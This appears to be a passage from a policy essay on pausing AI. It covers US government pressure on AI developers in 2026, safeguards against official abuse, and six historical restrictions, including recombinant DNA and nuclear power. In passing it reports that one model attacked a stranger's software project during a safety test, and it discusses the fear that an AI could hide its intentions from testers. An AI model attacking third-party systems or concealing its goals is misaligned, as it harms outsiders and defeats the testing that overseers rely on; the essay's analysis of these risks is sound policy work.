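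Hegseth stretched the word "manipulate" much as Patel expects "autonomy risk" to be stretched. But he did it using laws on government purchasing, without needing an AI safety law, and Patel lists other ways to pressure a company, such as power plant permits, antitrust cases and contracts with its partners. Congress can't prevent this kind of abuse by declining to regulate AI, although a badly written law could make it easier.

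### The June order and the unpublished rules

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government used another old power, export controls, to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the Commerce Department's letter as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

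The government may have had a real security concern, and the added safeguards may have done some good, but the order was a clumsy way to make the models safer. As worded, it would have kept out staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, whose test in July exposed Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project.

It also failed Yudkowsky's standard for lawful force, because Anthropic had no published rule it could have followed to avoid the shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and points out that Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, the government can suspend developers' most important products with little notice. Some critics of the order were therefore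 asking for more AI law, to give officials less freedom to improvise.

An executive order Trump had signed on June 2 set up a more regular system. Reddy reports in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a process for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. One critic predicted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the process would become compulsory licensing. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company went along with this but didn't want government vetting to become the normal way of releasing models.

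*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, describes the outcome as a de facto licensing system. In October the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether developers could share a covered model with other governments. Drivers would be in a similar position if the police enforced a secret speed limit. Even honest officers could treat them unfairly, and no one could prove it.

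### Safeguards

Policing offers several remedies for this kind of power, and the first is narrow laws. In 1992 Chicago made it a crime for anyone standing around "with no apparent purpose" near a suspected gang member to ignore a police order to move on. In three years the police gave more than 89,000 such orders and arrested more than 42,000 people. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1999 because it gave officers too much discretion.

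An AI law could avoid Patel's vague terms by limiting something measurable, such as the number of calculations in a training run. An official would find it hard to use that limit against a model for criticizing tariffs. But the limit would become outdated as algorithms improved, and someone would need the power to change it. Congress could require a public consultation and a vote before any change. In the discussion below Tabarrok's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly says he thinks companies would find a plain pause harder to twist to their advantage than more complicated rules. A strict limit can therefore leave officials less room for abuse than a flexible one.

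Judges are a second safeguard. Police, for example, normally need a judge's warrant to search a home. The Anthropic cases show that courts can restrain the government but can be slow and deferential. Lin's judgment came six months after the ban. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The June order ended before a court could have reached a final decision.

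A statute could require officials to justify an emergency order to a judge within days, or the order would lapse. The Supreme Court imposed a similar requirement on Maryland's film censors in 1965, making them go to court promptly and prove that a film was unlawful. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for model weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

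Independent oversight is harder to secure. Some cities have civilian boards that review complaints against the police, and an inspector general could do the same for an AI regulator. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, so an inspector general protects people only if the president can't easily remove them. Kokotajlo would rely more on openness. At a minimum, he wants companies to tell the public what their most capable internal systems can do. His most ambitious proposal is a single United Nations project in which many countries could watch the research, bring their own experts and vote on each major training run. No single government could use the project against its critics, though a group of governments still might.

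Finally, a power can expire unless lawmakers renew it. The part of the Patriot Act behind the phone records program had an expiry date, and Congress extended it several times while most Americans knew nothing about the program. After Snowden's leak, a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the government had misread the word "relevant" in the law. The next deadline came a few weeks later, and Congress used it to end the bulk collection. The safeguards eventually worked, but only after Snowden had broken the law to tell the public about the program. The secrecy of the 2026 framework creates the same problem.

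The two versions of the data center moratorium bill contain some of these safeguards. Both target new data centers, which are easier to define than catastrophic risk. The Senate version would end once AI was safe enough, but people could keep disputing whether it was, and whoever decided would have a lot of power. The House version would end once Congress enacted a comprehensive AI law, which leaves officials less to interpret. Neither version has a fixed end date, so a divided Congress could prolong the moratorium by doing nothing. With a fixed date, the restriction would end unless Congress renewed it, even if the danger remained.

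## What happened when other dangerous technologies were restricted?

Some earlier limits on dangerous technologies ended within a year, and others have lasted for decades. In each of the six cases here, it matters whether the limit covered the technology's use or its development, who could evade it, what benefits it prevented, what harm it avoided, and whether anyone lifted it.

### Recombinant DNA

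In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes could spread among people. Mertz gave up the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

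In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. This was a narrow restriction on development. Berg and Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that all scientists followed it.

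The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and decided to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment. The lowest was ordinary good practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

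Scientists obeyed the NIH rules less once there was money to be made. In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. Yi reports that they discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the clones, which they later destroyed. An observer in a laboratory there found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The rules covered natural genes from animals and people, so the biotechnology company Genentech legally avoided them by building an artificial insulin gene, and it had bacteria producing human insulin by September 1978.

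The NIH began relaxing its rules later that year. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and scientists had done millions of them with no documented harm to public health. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents this record as proof that careful regulation works, but the record would look the same if the experiments had been harmless, as Berg and Singer think they were. The restriction probably prevented very little harm. It also had few downsides, and Berg and Singer believe it won the public's trust and helped scientists avoid a stricter national law. Both had helped organize Asilomar, so they may remember it favorably, but Congress did consider several such laws and passed none.

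### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after Asilomar. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except for peaceful purposes. A vaccine company can therefore still grow anthrax, and the ban has prevented almost no useful work. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) report in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the convention has 188 member countries and that there is no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological weapon.

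Their account leaves out the worst failure of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly made medicines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

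The treaty has no inspectors, partly because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

It is hard to say how many attacks the Biological Weapons Convention has prevented, because countries already had other reasons to avoid biological weapons. The weapons are slow and unpredictable, and they can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union gained little from cheating, since its rivals still had nuclear weapons. A country that secretly broke a coordinated pause on AI might gain much more.

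### Nuclear power

The safety rules of the 1970s helped make new nuclear power stations in the United States too expensive, though no American law banned companies from building them. Utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors and ordered no new ones for about thirty years after 1978. They did so partly because of the rules, but also because demand for electricity was growing more slowly, interest rates were high, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public.

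Utilities burned coal and gas instead. European studies suggest that coal power kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. The figure for gas is about 3, and for nuclear power about 0.03, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 7.9 terawatt-hours a year

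so replacing it with coal would cost about 200 lives a year, and replacing it with gas would cost about 20.

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971. In 2017 the Australian researcher Peter Lang calculated that it could have prevented up to 9.5 million more if it had kept spreading at its early pace. This upper limit assumes that reactors would have replaced fossil fuels almost everywhere. A narrower study found that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

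Safety rules surely prevented some accidents. The Chernobyl reactor was of a type that American regulators would not have licensed. Its explosion may eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to the radiation, and some estimates for all of Europe are around 16,000. Even on the higher estimate, the slowdown would have had to prevent almost 600 Chernobyls to make up for the deaths Lang thinks it may have caused. If his figure is ten times too high, the slowdown would still have had to prevent about 60.

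Of the six cases, this one is most like a city that dismisses its patrol officers and then has more murders. Even two leading supporters of an AI ban, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, write in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that America "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry" through regulation. They also think the Food and Drug Administration causes more deaths by delaying good drugs than it prevents by stopping bad ones. They offer these examples as evidence that governments can hold back a technology. The examples are convincing on that point, but they also show that governments can hold back the wrong technology.

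### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Americans could use it at home, but companies could usually sell only weak versions abroad, with 40-bit keys. The government limited everyone's access abroad because some people would abuse the technology, and it wanted to keep reading the messages of hostile states, terrorists and criminals.

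The people the US government worried about could get encryption elsewhere. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Because the export rules didn't cover printed books, his supporters published the program's code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

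US export limits on encryption left honest customers abroad with worse protection. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student in California found the right one in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers discovered that hackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys allowed under the old export rules. The limits presumably helped intelligence agencies read some useful messages, but nobody outside the agencies knows how many.

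### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to change a human embryo's genes. Anyone born from such an embryo could pass the change on to their children. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of CRISPR, says that scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with informal discussions, then a published call for a ban, then a conference. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the procedure was safe and society broadly agreed to it. They supported continued laboratory research, so this was a use restriction.

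In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. The experiment had no good medical reason, since doctors could already safely keep a father from passing on the virus. Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from gene-edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui had also used forged ethics papers. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and China later made the procedure itself a crime.

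Opponents of defunding the police want to punish officers who commit abuses and leave the police force alone. A similar approach worked fairly well here, where the offender was punished and the research was left alone. One man's violation affected three children, and he announced it himself. For years afterwards, nobody confirmed another case. The ban has done little harm so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. It also doesn't cover treatments that edit a patient's own body cells. Britain approved the first of these in 2023, for sickle cell disease.

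The ban shows no sign of ending. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly allowed it. In 2025 several gene therapy organizations called for the ban to last another ten years.

### Gain-of-function research

In one kind of gain-of-function research, virologists make a virus more infectious or more deadly, usually to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams made a dangerous bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. After a series of accidents with other germs at government laboratories, the White House stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014.

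The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue their work throughout.

Officials also had trouble deciding which research the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH let an American group continue a project on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that the group had failed to promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker. The case shows how much a pause can depend on researchers reporting on themselves. It doesn't show that the project caused Covid-19, whose origin is still disputed.

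Experts disagree enormously about how much harm the pause avoided. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that a laboratory does such work. Suppose that the 11 projects without an exemption would each have amounted to one laboratory working for three years. The pause then removed 33 laboratory-years and a risk of

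33 × 0.01% ≈ 0.3% to 33 × 0.1% ≈ 3.3%

A 0.3% chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 30,000 expected deaths, a large harm compared with the delay of 11 projects. But Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, calculated that such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years, and if he is right, the pause prevented almost no expected deaths.

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a second pause, which covered a wider range of germs. He also ordered an end to federal funding for such research in countries including China, and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. By July the NIH had identified about 40 projects that might be affected, including work on tuberculosis. The deadline passed in September without a new policy.

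### Why some restrictions worked better than others

| Case | What the limit covered | Who could evade it | Good lost | Harm avoided | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 moratorium and 1976 rules | Development, in a few kinds of experiment | Almost nobody at first; later, companies and careless laboratories | A short delay | Probably very little | Moratorium after seven months; rules relaxed from 1978 |
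| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Development and production for hostile purposes | Any state willing to lie, as the Soviet Union did | Almost none | Possibly large | No |
| US nuclear power, from the 1970s | Construction and operation of all reactors | Utilities couldn't, but they could burn coal | Possibly millions of lives worldwide | Some accidents | No, though Congress voted in 2024 to speed up licensing |
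| US encryption exports, until 2000 | Sales abroad | Nearly anyone with a computer | Sales and security | Unknown | Mostly, in 2000 |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Use in pregnancies | A determined doctor | Little so far | Risks to children and their descendants | No |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 and from 2025 | Federal funding | Private and foreign laboratories | Some research on dangerous viruses | Between almost nothing and a few percent chance of a pandemic | First pause after three years; second still without a new policy at its deadline |

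The restrictions that did the least harm left people another way to get most of the benefits. Biologists could study DNA without using tumor viruses, and parents could have embryos screened. When a country stopped building reactors, by contrast, the alternative at the time was usually coal. Similarly, a drunk man can still get help if a city sends a paramedic instead of police, but sending nobody to a shooting leaves the people there without help.

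Encryption controls failed because anyone could easily copy the software. Regulators could easily enforce nuclear power rules because reactors are hard to hide and take years to build. Recombinant DNA research was harder to restrict than nuclear power but easier than encryption. The techniques were simple, but few laboratories had mastered them by 1974, and most of those depended on NIH money.

Restrictions also worked better when the people in charge could learn that they had been wrong. The NIH rules allowed for amendments, and within a few years scientists had tested the dangers and found them small. Berg and Singer recommend this approach for other hazards, and complain that governments often keep strict rules after a risk turns out to be minimal. Nuclear regulators had less reason to relax their rules, because people blame them for accidents but rarely for deaths from coal smoke that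 more nuclear power might have prevented.

International limits also have to be acceptable to rivals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that a proposal that locks in one nation's lead can't look fair to other countries. China could raise the same objection to an American plan to pause AI while America is ahead.

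### Restraint that nobody remembers

These six cases are famous, so they may not be representative. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that restraint has been far more common than most people realize. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

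Maas warns that cases in which people held back from developing a technology are easy to miss. Weapons that were planned but never built are much less well known than the atomic bomb. Historians may also say that an abandoned project could never have worked, when in fact someone decided that it was too dangerous. Anyone who looks only at the technologies that exist will therefore underestimate how often people have held back. Maas has collected about 160 possible examples, though he says that many need much more study.

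Maas's list mixes several kinds of case. It includes the early electric car, which he thinks lost ground partly because drivers saw gasoline cars as more masculine. Poor batteries are a more likely explanation. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, so giving them up took little restraint. Many of the other examples involve only one or two countries, and a decision by one country doesn't show that the world can stop.

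Maas himself doesn't expect AI to be easy to restrain. Countries have tended to give up a technology unilaterally when development was slow, the reward was uncertain, there was nothing to sell along the way and one institution controlled the project. But AI companies sell each new model as soon as it is ready, and they have many competitors.

### Would an AI pause ever end?

Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that a lasting ban might require a police state, also argued from history that a temporary pause could become permanent. He distinguished moratoriums that were soon lifted, such as those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, from those that became law, such as the bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

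A government could stop a technology indefinitely by passing an explicit ban, by repeatedly extending a short pause, or by writing rules so strict that nobody could meet them. Barnett's example of an extension is Germany, which announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the 2011 moratorium suspended a recent decision to keep the reactors running longer, so the example is weaker than it looks. American nuclear regulation is better evidence for his fear, since it held back an industry for decades without anyone voting to shut the industry down.

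Barnett gives two reasons why AI development would be especially hard to restart after a pause. First, many people worry that an AI system could hide its intentions, and if so, no test could prove it safe. He doubts that a company could provide such proof within decades. Second, chips would keep improving during the pause. Lifting it would let developers use all the new computing power at once, so AI might become much more capable very quickly. The longer the pause lasted, the larger this jump would be, and the more nervous governments would be about lifting the pause.

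Grace expects that people would want the technology back. In November 2026, she also objected to the attitude behind the fear of a permanent pause. She thinks people who would race ahead now in case a future society never restarts development are treating themselves as much more capable of acting than their successors, and accepting huge sacrifices to make the decision themselves.

History supports her view in cases where many people wanted the technology. Biologists and companies were eager to use recombinant DNA, and software companies lobbied hard against encryption controls. In both cases the restrictions were eased. The lasting bans on biological weapons and gene-edited babies cover things that few people want. AI has more than a billion users and the backing of some of the world's richest companies, so the pressure to lift a pause would be intense. But nuclear power also had rich supporters,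 and for decades they failed to overcome the restrictions on it.

wolajacy, who thinks a pause would scare off investors for good, names two forces behind AI progress: the growth of investment and the falling price of computing. Only the second would survive a pause. But cheaper computing would itself make a restart easier. If the price halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $63 million after ten years, because

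$1 billion ÷ 2⁴ ≈ $63 million

Far more investors could afford that. This reply doesn't work for the kind of ban Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would also stop work on better chips.

A long pause is a mistake only if the danger has passed. The ban on biological weapons is fifty years old, and its age isn't controversial. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes to lift a moratorium once people have "justified confidence" that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe, and to allow more kinds of AI as understanding improves. The NIH treated recombinant DNA in much the same way. But biologists could test their fears by doing the risky experiments in sealed laboratories, while AI researchers under a moratorium would have to learn about more capable systems by studying weaker ones. Barnett's fear would be reasonable if a pause had no end date and no achievable test for lifting it.

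### How far this applies to AI

AI is useful for almost everything, so a broad limit could do the same kind of harm as the slowdown in nuclear power. The harm would be just as hard to see, because nobody can name the patients a delayed drug would have saved. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a ban could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone and make exceptions for medical AI. But a chip that helps design a drug can also help train a forbidden model, so governments could safely allow only the activities that inspectors could tell apart from dangerous ones.

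The number of people who could evade a limit on AI depends on what it covers. People can copy a published model as easily as they copied PGP, and a government that tried to recall one would probably fail in the same way. Training a new leading model still takes an enormous number of chips, which makes it more like enriching uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this difference, but says that monitoring chips would be much harder if developers could train a dangerous model on only a few chips or on many small, scattered groups of them. It also cites Asilomar as a reason for some hope, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The insulin race suggests that researchers will be less likely to comply as the potential reward grows, and the potential reward for AI is already far greater than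 it was for insulin.

The largest difference between AI and these earlier technologies is how fast AI advances. The NIH took 17 months after Asilomar to issue its rules, and virologists waited three years for theirs. In 2026 AI models took about eight months to go from first beating the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network to breaking into its hardest one. Rules written at the NIH's pace would describe models that developers had already replaced. A pause that everyone obeyed would give officials time to catch up, as the moratorium did in 1974. If only some developers obeyed it, the others could make years of progress before the rules were ready.
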